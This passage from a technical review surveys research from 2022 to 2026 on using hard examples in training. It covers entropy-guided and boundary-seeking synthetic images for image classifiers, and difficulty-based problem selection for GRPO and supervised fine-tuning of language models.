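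The hard images changed during training. Early guided pictures of a school bus had odd colours or were grey, and later ones had unusual shapes and viewpoints. Images that the network misclassified when they joined the dataset had also been easier for it at earlier checkpoints. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues take this as evidence that difficulty shifts during training and a fixed ranking goes out of date. Some of the effect comes from the method, though, because the generator made each batch to be hard for the network at that point, not for its earlier versions.

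### Choosing from a pool or generating directly

Entropy guidance approximates generating a huge pool of images and keeping each with a probability proportional to e^(sH), where H is the entropy of the classifier's prediction and s is the guidance strength. It does this by adding s∇H to the score. With s = 2, an image on which the classifier is split evenly between two classes (H = 0.69) is four times as likely to appear as an equally realistic one on which it is certain. Guidance takes slightly more computation per image than ordinary generation, but avoids generating images that would then be discarded.

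The 2025 paper directly compares selecting hard images with generating them, using ImageNet-100. Both versions trained for 17,000 steps on 130,000 unguided images, then added another 130,000 images all at once and trained for 33,000 more steps. For selection, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues generated pools of 130,000 to 2.4 million images and kept the 130,000 with the highest entropy. For generation, they made 130,000 guided images and varied the guidance strength.

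Both approaches gave higher accuracy than adding random images, which is equivalent to selecting from a pool of only 130,000. Direct generation gained more than selection at its best setting. A guided image took 1.82 times as long to make as an ordinary one, but selection had to discard so many images to reach similar accuracy that direct generation took about a fifth of the time overall. These figures imply that selection needed roughly nine generated images for every one it kept. At the largest pool size, it used 18.

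Accuracy fell again beyond a certain pool size or guidance strength. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues suspect that the most uncertain images include outliers that damage training. An image that no longer shows its object, or that fits two classes equally well, would have high entropy however good the classifier was.

This is the cleanest available comparison of selection with generation, since both used the same diffusion model, number of training images and number of steps. However, it covers only one round of additions on one dataset, and its setting favours generation because the candidates were synthetic, so even the discarded images took compute to make. Selecting from a large existing collection of real images only requires scoring them.

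### A theorem that predicts the rise and fall

Askari-Hemmat and colleagues also analysed a linear classifier in a set-up much like the teacher and student of the 2022 pruning theory. The teacher has weights w₀, and each input x consists of d independent normally distributed numbers. Only hard examples are kept, meaning those near the boundary of an existing classifier with weights w_s, where |w_s·x| ≤ ξ. A new classifier ŵ trains on these examples with a squared loss and a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² on large weights.

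The theorem gives the test error of ŵ when the dimension d and the number of examples grow together in a fixed ratio:

test error → Φ( −m₀ / √(ν₀ − m₀²) )

Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function. Up to a common scale, m₀ is the mean of the margin y ŵ·x on test examples and ν₀ is the mean of its square. The error therefore falls when the mean margin grows relative to its spread. Selection affects the result through the share of examples kept, the angle between w_s and w₀, and a few averages that depend on how much the kept examples still vary along w_s.

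The formula is more reliable for the shape of the curve than for its level, because it assumes the margin is normally distributed, which is only approximately true in this model. A perfect classifier with ŵ = w₀ makes no errors, but its margin is the absolute value of a normal variable, and the formula gives an error of about 9% from the margin's mean and variance. The discrepancy is smaller when the classifier is far from perfect.

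The exact error depends only on the angle between ŵ and w₀, as in the pruning theory. The table gives the error for one case, with four kept examples per input dimension, w_s 26 degrees away from w₀, and λ = 0.01 applied to the average loss on the kept examples. The number of training examples stays the same, so keeping a smaller share requires a larger pool.

| Share of the pool kept | Size of pool per training example | Test error |
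|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 13.0% |
| Hardest half | 2 | 7.5% |
| Hardest quarter | 4 | 8.9% |
| Hardest tenth | 10 | 21.5% |

Selection helps at first because examples near the boundary determine its position more precisely than distant ones. It then hurts because the rule has removed every example with a large value along w_s, so the remaining examples hardly vary in that direction. The penalty shrinks the corresponding weight towards zero, and ŵ turns away from w₀. The same happens without a penalty when there are fewer kept examples than dimensions.

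The theorem reproduces the rise and fall, but in the linear model every label is correct and no example is an outlier, so the fall comes from a loss of variety alone. Heavily selected images could therefore harm a classifier even if all of them were valid. The experiments don't distinguish between this explanation and the one suggested for the images.

The analysis also gives a reason to generate examples in rounds. As ŵ trains on examples chosen by w_s, it diverges from w_s, so examples that were hard for w_s may be easy for ŵ. Deliberate Practice updates the guiding classifier with every batch.

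### Synthetic images alone against real ones

Despite its efficiency, training on generated images remained far behind training on real photographs. The table compares classifiers on the full ImageNet. The second row shows earlier work by Fan and colleagues (2024), who generated 64 million images without feedback from the classifier. ImageNet-V2 is a fresh test set collected in the same way as the original. ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings, ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions, and ImageNet-A contains difficult natural photographs.

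| Training images | ImageNet | V2 | Sketch | R | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million real | 82.6 | 70.9 | 32.5 | 44.6 | 29.4 |
| 64 million generated, no feedback | 54.0 | 46.0 | 32.4 | 52.5 | 9.4 |
| 9.1 million, Deliberate Practice | 55.1 | 49.3 | 36.0 | 57.2 | 13.4 |

Deliberate Practice matched the larger synthetic set with a seventh of the images, but it was 27.5 points behind real data on the ImageNet validation set. It beat real data by 12.6 points on ImageNet-R and 3.5 on ImageNet-Sketch. Most of the advantage on ImageNet-R doesn't come from hard examples, since the unguided images already led by 7.9 points there. Diffusion models produce drawings as readily as photographs, as the toucans showed, so a classifier trained on their output sees many styles. On V2 and ImageNet-A, the two out-of-distribution sets made of natural photographs, real data was ahead by 16 points or more.

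Askari-Hemmat and colleagues also compared four diffusion models as generators. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older model, gave 59.2% accuracy on ImageNet-100, while the newest gave 52.8%. They suspect that newer models produce prettier but less varied pictures.

The classifier was trained on no real images, but the method used real validation images, 50,000 of them for ImageNet, to decide when to generate new training images. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues also used the ImageNet-100 validation images to choose the guidance strength. To check for overfitting, they tested the classifier on the real training images, which it had never seen, and got 55.7%, slightly above the validation score. So the reported accuracy is sound, but anyone applying the method would still need labelled real images, about 50 per class in these experiments.

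### Making more of the images learned slowly

Earlier diffusion-based methods for adding synthetic images to a real training set often enlarged it by 10 to 30 times to get a good result. In *Do We Need All the Synthetic Data?*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025) proposed generating new versions only of the images that a network learns slowly. Their method, TADA, trains a network for a few epochs, splits the training images into two clusters by the network's outputs, and picks the cluster with the higher average loss. This cluster contained about 30% of the images in CIFAR-10 and about 40% in CIFAR-100. In their tests, clustering worked better than picking the images with the highest loss or those the network misclassified.

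TADA then adds noise to each chosen photograph, stopping halfway, and uses a diffusion model to remove it with a prompt such as "a photo of a dog". The result keeps the animal but changes the details. Using 50 of the 100 denoising steps worked best. Fewer steps gave near-copies, and more gave pictures too far from the original. Starting from pure noise instead of the photograph made the classifier worse than using no generated images.

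The method treats the slowly learned images as already hard and gives the network several versions of them to make them easier to learn. It contains no term that makes images harder.

Copying the slow images instead of regenerating them worked if each appeared twice, but more copies hurt. Nguyen and colleagues explain this with a small network trained on images that each contain one useful feature and some random noise. If an image appears k times, the network learns both its feature and its noise k times as strongly. A regenerated image has the same feature but fresh noise, so only the feature accumulates. Consistent with this, copying worked best on CIFAR-10 when each image appeared twice, and generation when each appeared five times.

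Nguyen and colleagues compared TADA with two controls on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. One regenerated the same number of images, chosen at random, and the other regenerated every image. All three methods added one new version of each image they regenerated. TADA had clearly lower test error than both controls, although regenerating every image produced 2.5 to 3 times as many new images as TADA did.

TADA's reported improvements across datasets and networks reach 2.8%, with the largest on Tiny ImageNet. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, ordinary training with TADA beat sharpness-aware minimisation, an optimiser that makes training take about twice as long. Gains were larger where the baseline was poor. A ConvNeXt network on CIFAR-10 went from 37.3% error to 27.4%, but good networks make far fewer errors than that on CIFAR-10. These gains are all in-distribution, apart from some fine-tuning tests.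 On a set of 102 flower species, applying an existing augmentation method, DiffuseMix, to only the slow images lowered the error from 8.6% with no augmentation to 8.1%, while applying it to every image raised the error to 8.9%.

The 30% to 40% is the share of photographs that the method regenerates. If 30% of the photographs are slow to learn, making five versions of each more than doubles the dataset. The extra versions take little additional compute because they come from different stages of the same denoising run.

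TADA's labels are probably more reliable than those from entropy guidance, since each generated image starts from a real one and nothing pushes it towards another class. But mislabelled photographs are slow to learn, so TADA is likely to choose them and generate several new images with the same wrong label.

### Mixing two people into a third

Rahimi and Marcel (2026), in *ScoreMix*, assign hard images to new classes, which avoids the question of whether they still belong to their original ones. They work on face recognition, where privacy and licences often rule out large external models, so they train both the recogniser and the diffusion model from scratch on the same 160,000 photographs of 10,000 people. At each denoising step, the diffusion model computes one score for person A and one for person B, and the sampler follows their average to produce a face between the two. They make 20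 such faces for each of 10,000 pairs and treat every pair as a new person, which increases the number of classes in the recogniser from 10,000 to 20,000.

For the original recogniser, a mixed face lies close to the decision boundary between its two sources, so it is hard in the usual sense. Labelling it A would be half wrong, but the new label C is correct as long as the 20 faces from one pair look like the same person. Rahimi and Marcel report that these faces form compact groups in the embedding space.

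The best pairs to mix were surprising, because hard-negative mining would suggest mixing people who look alike. The table gives the average of six scores on three difficult face benchmarks, with distances between people measured in the recogniser's embedding space.

| Added faces | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 63.8 |
| Mixtures of the closest pairs | 64.9 |
| Mixtures of the most distant pairs | 67.4 |

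Rahimi and Marcel had expected this, reasoning that an imperfect generator can't capture the subtle differences between two similar people, so a mixture of them teaches the recogniser little. Both rows use the same number of faces and the same sampler, so the 2.5-point gap is a fair measure of the effect of pair choice. The paper also lists a "random" strategy at 66.2, but those scores come from AugGen, an earlier method that mixes differently, so they don't show what random pairs would achieve with ScoreMix. If 66.2 is roughly right for ScoreMix too, picking distant pairs adds about 1.3 points to the 2.3 gained from mixing at all. A separate experiment controls for the volume of data by using unmixed faces from the same generator.

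A standard recogniser trained with the added faces also beat a larger one trained without them, and took 4.1 hours to train instead of 5.6, not counting the time to train the diffusion model and generate the faces. The method also helped on the full ImageNet, with soft labels split between the two source classes, but the evidence there is thin. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 43.5% to 44.5%, far below what that network normally reaches on ImageNet.

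### Generators and filters that look for the boundary

Two methods from 2026 define usefulness more elaborately than by entropy. Moturu, Goldenberg and Taati (2026), in *LiBaGS*, leave the generator alone and filter its output. Each candidate gets a value r, the product of three factors: how close it is to the decision boundary, the entropy of the prediction, and how much it resembles real data. The third factor addresses the outliers that may have spoiled heavy selection by entropy. The number of candidates the method wants in any region of feature space is then

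√(r/λ) − (number of real examples there), or zero if that is negative

where λ is set by the total budget. Suppose two regions are equally valuable, with √(r/λ) = 20, and contain 30 and 5 real examples. The first gets nothing and the second gets 15. Selection also stops on its own, once the next candidate would add too little.

The method also changes the labels near the boundary, replacing the generator's label with a mixture of that label and the prediction of a model trained on the real data. If that model gives a picture generated as a cat a cat probability of 0.45, the mixed label with a typical setting might be 0.52 cat and 0.48 dog. For a classifier that predicts 0.45, this shrinks the gradient at the output from 0.55 to 0.07. Because the softer label removes most of the example's difficulty, the picture does little harm if it really shows a dog, but the classifier also learns little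 if it is a good picture of an unusual cat.

Moturu and colleagues gave every method they compared, including random selection from the same pool, the same number of synthetic examples. The three tasks were a two-dimensional toy problem, telling a handwritten 3 from an 8, and telling cats from dogs in CIFAR-10 with 25 real images per class.

| Training data | Toy problem | 3 or 8 | Cat or dog |
|---|---|---|---|
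| Real only | 88.6 | 93.9 | 80.4 |
| Plus random candidates | 93.0 | 94.9 | 81.2 |
| Plus highest-entropy candidates | 94.4 | 94.7 | 81.0 |
| Plus LiBaGS selection | 94.5 | 95.4 | 81.6 |

On cats and dogs, LiBaGS's gain over random candidates is 0.4 points, about six of the 1,600 test images, and the standard deviation between runs is 1.6 points. The benefit is clearer on the toy problem, but Moturu and colleagues built that problem with a gap in the real data near the decision boundary, which is what LiBaGS is designed to find. Choosing by entropy beat random choice only on the toy problem. The entropy row uses Deliberate Practice's criterion without its guided generation or repeated rounds, so it is weak evidence about the full method.

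Kim, Esmaeili and Qiu (2026), in *Steering Diffusion Models via Class-Contrastive Influence for Few-Shot Medical Classification*, change the generator itself. They start from an observation about medical scans. After adapting Stable Diffusion to 32 breast ultrasound images per class, they generated two sets of 20 images per class that looked equally plausible. Adding one raised the classifier's AUC from 0.827 to 0.853, and adding the other lowered it to 0.821. (AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.)

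To find the useful images in advance, Kim and colleagues compare gradients. For each generated image, they compute the gradient of the classifier's loss and measure its cosine similarity with the gradients of validation images. As in ToV, a training step on an image helps the validation images with similar gradients, and it harms those with opposite ones. Their score, class-contrastive influence, is

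(μ₀ − μ₁)² / √(σ₀² + σ₁²)

where μ₀ and μ₁ are the mean similarities with validation images of class 0 and class 1, and σ₀² and σ₁² are the variances. A high score means that the image affects the two classes in clearly different ways. Plain similarity with the whole validation set had no relation to classification performance, because what helps one class tends to hurt the other. The new score did correlate with validation loss, but weakly, at r = −0.24.

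A reinforcement learning procedure uses the score as its reward and adjusts the diffusion model to make high-scoring images more likely. The classifier supplies the gradients and, unlike in Deliberate Practice, stays fixed during this stage.

Kim and colleagues use logistic regression to show why the reward favours hard images. The input that creates the largest gap between μ₀ and μ₁ is a weighted average of all the validation examples, with every weight positive. If the examples have similar sizes, this average is close to the centre of the dataset, which is nearer to the decision boundary than the average of either class. They present the result as intuition for deep networks, not a guarantee.

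The same result creates a problem with labels, because the best input doesn't depend on whether the image is meant to be benign or malignant, so the reward pulls both kinds of image towards the same point. Squaring the difference also discards its sign, so an image whose gradient helps the wrong class can score as highly as one whose gradient helps the right class. (The version for more than two classes keeps the sign.) In the experiments, the features of generated benign and malignant images did move closer together as the reward rose. Only the diffusion model's earlier adaptation to real scans and stopping within 30 epochs keep the images in their class, and a scan halfway between benign and malignant may have no correct label.

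Kim and colleagues report higher accuracy than other diffusion-based augmentation methods on several medical benchmarks with 16 or 32 labelled images per class, and better robustness when the test data differ from the training data. Images generated after reinforcement learning also gave a higher AUC than those generated before it, which is the relevant comparison for judging the reward. But the reward needs labelled validation images, and with so few training examples, it is unclear how much a classifier would gain from training on some of those images directly.

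## 2024 to 2026: hard problems in the training of language models

Developers first train a language model to predict large amounts of text, and Rho-1's method of selecting individual tokens applies at this stage. They then train it on much smaller sets of problems with known answers. They can select existing problems for their difficulty or have another model write new ones. Whether hard problems help depends largely on which of two training methods they use.

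Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on problems paired with good answers, minimising the cross-entropy of each answer token by token. As in image classification, an example that the model gets badly wrong has a high loss and a large gradient.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and receives a reward for each. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its R1 reasoning model, is a widely used algorithm for problems with checkable answers. Each step works as follows:

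1. The model writes a group of answers, often eight, to the same problem.
2. A program gives each answer a reward, usually 1 if the final result is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The algorithm converts each reward r_i into an advantage, (r_i − r̄)/s, where r̄ is the group's mean reward and s its standard deviation.
4. The update makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely.

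If four of eight answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 0.94 and each wrong one −0.94. If only one is correct, it has an advantage of 2.47 and the others have −0.35 each. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are zero and the problem produces no gradient, however long the answers were.

A difficult problem here is one the model rarely solves. If the model solves a problem with probability p, a group of eight independent attempts is all correct with probability p⁸ and all wrong with probability (1 − p)⁸, so the chance of a useful mixed group is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

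| Success rate p | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a mixed group | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.34 |

Mixed groups also differ in how much they contribute to the update. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, proves that the total size of a group's advantages is proportional to the standard deviation of its rewards. On average, a problem with a success rate of 0.05 therefore contributes about a quarter as much as one with a success rate of 0.5. *Improving Data Efficiency for LLM Reinforcement Fine-tuning Through Difficulty-targeted Online Data Selection* (2025) proves that the expected gradient is largest at a success rate of 0.5.

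Many problems are too easy or too hard for a model to learn from. Before training, Koyluoglu had Qwen3-1.7B, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, try each of 37,970 competition-style maths problems eight times. It failed every attempt on 34.3% of them and solved 17.1% every time. Larger groups of answers only partly solve this. When training drew problems at random, 62% of groups gave no gradient with four answers per group, 48% with eight, 37% with 16 and 31% with 32.

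### Training on the hardest tenth

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, tested which problems to keep if only a tenth can be used. They worked mainly on GSM8K, which has 7,473 grade-school maths problems for training. They estimated each problem's difficulty from five attempts by the model before training, then ran GRPO on the easiest, middle, hardest or a random tenth. Every run had 1,000 steps, with one problem and eight answers per step. The table gives the rise in test accuracy in percentage points.

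| Model | Easiest tenth | Middle tenth | Random tenth | Hardest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 34.9 | 39.4 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 36.2 | 37.3 |

The hardest tenth did best for all three models, but beat a random tenth by only 1.1 to 4.7 points. The much larger gaps in the table come from how badly the easiest problems did. (The abstract claims gains of up to 47%, a figure that appears in none of the paper's tables.)

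The share of mixed groups explains much of the ranking. On GSM8K, 30% to 40% of steps on the hardest tenth had a mixed group, against 4% to 8% on the easiest. The share does not easily explain why the middle tenth gained less than the random tenth, since it gave at least as many mixed groups. For Llama-3.1-8B, which started much weaker on these problems, the choice of tenth mattered little. Gains ranged from 36.5 points with the easiest tenth to 40.3 with the hardest, and even the easiest tenth gave mixed groups in 21% of steps.

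Pikus and colleagues also used a task of tracking objects through a series of swaps. Training on the hardest tenth of the problems again worked best, raising Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 13.6 points, while training on a random tenth lowered it by 1.6. But a tenth is only 12 problems, and each of the 125 test problems is worth 0.8 points.

Pikus and colleagues conclude that hard examples also improve out-of-distribution accuracy. Their evidence is a test of Qwen3-4B on 15 questions from AIME 2025, a much harder competition for school students, with eight attempts at each question. The model solved 33.3% of the questions at least once before training and 40.0% after training on the hardest tenth. That is an increase from five questions to six, which could easily be chance.

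### When hard examples damage supervised fine-tuning

In *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite for supervised fine-tuning. They asked Qwen2.5-VL, a model that takes both images and text, to name the object in each of about 10,000 ImageNet photographs from 100 classes, with eight attempts per photograph. They called a photograph easy if all eight answers were right, hard if all eight were wrong, and medium otherwise. They then fine-tuned the model on equal numbers of each kind. The table gives the change in accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter version.

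| Training images | ImageNet | ImageNet-R (paintings, cartoons) | ImageNet-A (difficult photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | +1.0 | +2.1 | +1.0 |
| Medium | +7.3 | +1.4 | +1.4 |
| Hard | +7.1 | −14.1 | −6.2 |

Hard images improved accuracy on ImageNet, the in-distribution test, as much as medium ones did, but sharply reduced accuracy on both out-of-distribution sets. Hard images also hurt the 3-billion-parameter version, lowering its ImageNet-R score by 9.3 points, compared with 1.4 points for medium images. The effect was much weaker on a second task, drawing a box around an object described in a sentence. After training on hard examples, the larger model lost 1.0 point on one out-of-distribution test and gained 0.4 on the other.

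Hard images made up 13.5% of the ordinary training set. When Lu and colleagues mixed just 5% of them into the easy and medium images, accuracy fell by 3.7 points on ImageNet-R and 2.5 on ImageNet-A. Hard images also produced larger gradients throughout training, which fits the idea that they dominate the updates. Some are probably mislabelled or ambiguous. Others may be hard only because the model used a different name for the object, since Lu and colleagues required an exact match with the label. Learning a dataset's naming habits would raise the ImageNet score without helping much elsewhere.

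GRPO filters out these images automatically, because eight wrong answers give no gradient. Lu and colleagues suggest that this filtering explains much of why reinforcement learning often generalises better than supervised fine-tuning. To test this, they removed the hard images before supervised fine-tuning and compared the result with GRPO on the full set, again with the larger model.

| Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
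|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 78.3 | 57.3 | 41.1 |
| Fine-tuning on all images | 93.7 | 49.6 | 39.1 |
| Fine-tuning on medium images | 92.2 | 55.8 | 42.5 |
| Fine-tuning on easy and medium images | 91.4 | 55.9 | 44.6 |
| GRPO on all images | 90.8 | 51.4 | 43.7 |

Removing hard images lowered the score on ImageNet by about two points and raised it on each of the outside sets by more than five. Filtering matched or beat GRPO and ran 4.9 times faster on ImageNet, including the time to sort the images. However, every method left this model worse on ImageNet-R than it had been at the start, so filtering reduced the decline there but did not improve generalisation.

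The two studies are compatible, because they use different algorithms and mean different things by "hard". Pikus and colleagues took the problems with the lowest success rates in only five attempts. A model that solves a problem a fifth of the time has a 33% chance of failing all five, so their hardest tenth could include many problems that the model sometimes solves. GRPO learned from those problems, which Lu and colleagues would call medium, and wasted computation on the rest. All eight attempts at Lu and colleagues' hard images had failed, but supervised fine-tuning still pushed the model towards the images' labels.

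The studies also test different kinds of generalisation. Lu and colleagues changed the style of the images, while Pikus and colleagues mostly tested on problems like those in training. Hard images helped on ImageNet itself, much as rare memorised photographs did in Feldman and Zhang's experiments.

### Easy training data for hard tests

For a hard test, it may be unnecessary to train on hard examples at all. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, defined difficulty mainly by human standards, such as school grade, an expert's rating or the number of reasoning steps. They gave language models either easy or hard examples and tested them on hard questions. To compare the two, they calculated

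(accuracy with easy data − accuracy with none) / (accuracy with hard data − accuracy with none)

Training Llama-2-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model, on easy data usually gave between 70% and 100% of the improvement on hard questions that training on hard data gave. For example, if a model scores 40% on hard questions with no training data, 50% after training on hard data and 48% after training on easy data, the easy data gives 80% of the improvement. The tests covered school science, college science, general knowledge and the maths word problems in GSM8K.

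Hase and colleagues mostly put eight or ten examples in the prompt. They also trained a linear classifier on the model's internal representations and fine-tuned the model, with 160 examples in each case. So little data probably can't teach much college physics. They suggest that the examples draw out knowledge the model already has, and that easy examples do this nearly as well as hard ones. The result is therefore weaker evidence about larger training runs, which may teach new skills. They could not rule out that the models had seen the test questions in pretraining.

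People can label easy data more cheaply and accurately than hard data. When hard examples cost twice as much to collect, spending the same budget on easy ones more often than not gave higher accuracy on hard questions. Easy data also gave higher accuracy when 10% of its labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong. It helped less when the gap in difficulty was very wide. Llama-2-70B recovered 74% of the benefit of college-level science questions when its prompt contained eighth-grade ones, and 57% when it contained third-grade ones.

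Swayamdipta and colleagues had measured difficulty by training behaviour instead of human judgement, and found that smaller models did worse after training on easy examples. Hase and colleagues attribute such differences to the amount that newer models learn in pretraining. Their measures of difficulty also correlated only weakly with each other, so a question that is easy by one measure may be hard by another.

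### Following the edge of what a model can solve

In GRPO, the best problems to train on are those the model solves some of the time, and this set changes during training. Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, tracked 1,495 GSM8K problems during ordinary GRPO. Of the 270 that started with a success rate between 37.5% and 62.5%, only 56 were still in that range at the end.

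A common solution, DAPO, generates groups of answers, discards those that are all right or all wrong, and continues until the batch is full. This bases the selection on the current model's actual results but spends computation on answers that are discarded. Koyluoglu's method instead predicts which problems will give mixed groups before the model generates any answers. It sorts the problems into nine bins by how many of eight attempts the untrained model got right. For each bin, it keeps an estimate of how much rewards currently vary within a group, along with the uncertainty of that estimate. To pick a problem, it draws a random value for each bin based on the estimate and its uncertainty, then takes a problem from the bin with the highest value. It therefore mostly uses the bins with the highest estimates but sometimes returns to neglected ones, in case they have become useful.

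The table compares these methods on 500 held-out problems. Each training step used eight problems with eight answers each, and each method had its own tuned learning rate. The untrained model scored 37.5%.

| Method | Accuracy | Training groups with no gradient | Answers generated per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random problems | 40.2 | 46% | 64 |
| Remove never-solved and always-solved problems once | 41.2 | 18% | 64 |
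| Koyluoglu's bins | 42.3 | 11% | 64 |
| DAPO | 42.5 | 0% | 137 |

DAPO and the bins reached similar accuracy, but DAPO generated about twice as many answers during training. Building the bins took another 303,760 answers, from eight attempts at every problem, which is 19 times as many as a whole training run with the bins. The bins therefore save computation over DAPO only after about 17 runs on the same problems, unless an estimate of difficulty that needs less computation works as well. Koyluoglu thinks that fewer attempts, or attempts at only part of the pool, may be enough.

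This set-up was also one of the two where the bins helped most. Across ten combinations of problems and answers per step, the bins beat random choice by 0.6 points on average but did worse in three. The best result with the bins was 42.9%, against 41.6% for random choice. The gain in the set-up above fell from 2.0 points to 0.5 when Koyluoglu doubled the size of the LoRA, the small trainable add-on to the network.

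Removing useless groups does not by itself explain the gains, because the share that the bins removed did not correlate with the improvement in accuracy across the ten combinations. The variety of difficulty within a step was a better predictor, but raising it directly helped much less than the correlation suggested. SPaCe, an existing method that favours problems with low rewards, used 54% of its training on problems that the untrained model never solved, and scored only 0.4 points above random selection.

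The results were mixed out of distribution. On MATH500, a separate set of competition problems, the bins gained about 1 point, half their gain on the held-out problems. On a programming task, they gained 1.3 points on held-out problems from the same source. They scored up to 1.0 point higher on one outside programming test and up to 1.5 points lower on another, both within the variation between runs.

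Training on problems slightly beyond the middle of the difficulty range may also help. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K problems in successive bands of difficulty, re-estimating each problem's success rate from eight attempts during training. The table gives average test accuracy over three runs.

| Problems used | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| All (ordinary GRPO) | 64.4 |
| 3 to 5 correct out of 8, throughout | 64.5 |
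| All, in a fixed order from easy to hard | 65.2 |
| Easier bands first, ending with 2 to 4 correct | 65.9 |
| The same, then 1 to 3 correct | 64.1 |

Training only at medium difficulty did no better than ordinary GRPO. Moving on to the slightly harder band added 1.5 points, but moving one band further lost that gain. Every group in the hardest band contains both correct and incorrect answers, so a lack of gradient can't explain the fall. When only one answer in eight is correct, it gets a very large advantage, and it may sometimes be a lucky guess. But Li and colleagues had no control that kept training on problems with 2 to 4 correct answers, so some of the fall may come from longer training. All the differences are small, and the fixed easy-to-hard order came within 0.7 points of the best result even though its difficulty estimates were out of date.

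Results can depend more on random variation between runs than on the difficulty schedule. In *When Does Closed-Loop Curriculum Adaptation Help GRPO?*, Pant, Tonmoy and Fu (2026) used Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, and which is harder with more numbers. Over four runs, ordinary GRPO averaged 26.4%, a fixed easy-to-hard schedule 35.0%, and a schedule that adjusted its pace to the model's progress 42.4%. But ordinary GRPO scored 43.2% and 47.0% in two of the runs and 7.7% in each of the other two. The schedules may help mainly by preventing these very low scores.

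Mining in the older sense, collecting a model's errors, can also work with GRPO. In *CheXPO-v2*, Liang, An and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to answer questions about chest X-rays, then gathered questions that it got wrong or answered correctly with low confidence. GRPO with 1,000 mined training questions reached 82.3% to 82.8%, against 77.2% with 1,000 random ones. An unmined sample, apparently spread evenly over question types, reached 80.5%, so more than half of the gain may come from balancing the question types. The test questions came from the same sources as the training questions.

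### Problems beyond reach

Better selection may make a model more consistent without letting it solve new problems. Koyluoglu gave each trained model 16 attempts at every held-out problem. Averaged over the ten combinations, models trained with the bins solved 15.1% of the problems on all 16 attempts, against 14.2% with random choice, and solved 75.0% at least once, against 75.5%. The untrained model had already solved most of the newly reliable problems on 12 to 15 of 16 attempts.

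GRPO cannot learn from a problem that the model never solves, however the training problems are chosen. Even at a success rate of one in 1,000, fewer than 1% of groups of eight attempts contain a correct answer. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) collects competition problems that popular open models are unlikely to solve in 1,024 attempts. Several small models already trained with reinforcement learning, including DeepScaleR-1.5B, also did poorly on them.

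One way to use such problems is to make them easier. *GHPO* (2025) adds part of a worked solution to problems that the model can't yet solve, and reports higher accuracy than ordinary GRPO on five of six benchmarks. Ordering the problems from easy to hard raised the average score by less, and scored below ordinary GRPO on AIME 2024 and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. TADA similarly generated easier-to-learn versions of photographs that a network learned slowly.

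### Problems written for a model's weaknesses

Another option is to write new problems on the topics where the model fails, at a level that it can sometimes manage. Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SwS*, do this in five steps:

1. Run GRPO on an existing set of problems. Mark a problem as a weakness if the model's success rate never reaches 50% and falls over time.
2. Extract the mathematical concepts in these problems and recombine them within each subject, with more combinations for subjects where the model fails more often.
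3. Have a 70-billion-parameter model write new problems from the combinations, and have language models rate them and reject the poor ones.
4. Have a strong reasoning model solve each new problem several times, and keep it only if at least half of the answers agree.
5. Keep problems that the model in training solves about 25% to 75% of the time, then continue training on old and new problems together.

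The last step keeps problems for which a group of eight answers includes both correct and incorrect ones at least 90% of the time. The fourth step protects the labels, although a mistake that the solver makes consistently would still pass. It probably also removes some of the hardest valid problems, because the solver's answers disagree most on those.

Liang, Li and colleagues compared the result with a model trained for the same number of steps on the original problems alone. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 56.7% across eight maths benchmarks with the new problems and 46.7% without them. The gain was 2.5 points for the 3-billion-parameter model and 7.7 points for the 32-billion-parameter model.

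The size of the 7-billion-parameter model's gain depends partly on how AIME is scored. The 2024 and 2025 contests have 30 questions each, and the eight-benchmark average uses a single attempt at each question. On AIME 2024, the gain was 16.7 points with one attempt but 3.8 points when averaged over 32 attempts. Using the 32-attempt scores for both contests reduces the average gain across the eight benchmarks from 10.0 points to 8.3.

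The comparison also doesn't show that the gain came from targeting weaknesses. The model trained on about 40,000 new problems in addition to the original 12,000, and untargeted new problems might have helped too. Open-Reasoner-7B is a tougher comparison, because other researchers trained it from the same starting model on a curated set of human-written problems. It averaged 53.3%, or 54.7% with the 32-attempt AIME scores, against 55.5% for the model with generated problems. The generated problems therefore roughly matched good existing ones here, although the two models differ in more than their training problems.

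*MathSmith* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to write very difficult problems, with rewards for sound structure, deep reasoning and consistent solutions. The paper reports relative improvements of 9.8% to 18.1% over other methods on AIME and Olympiad problems. A 10% relative gain on a score of 20% would be 2 percentage points, which is less than one question on a 30-question contest.

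*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that adding problems to reinforcement learning does not guarantee a gain, because the mix of difficulty also matters. In its method, a teacher model writes a programming problem based on real pieces of code, then rewrites it over several turns, changing the difficulty each time. The intermediate versions give the training set a range of difficulty.

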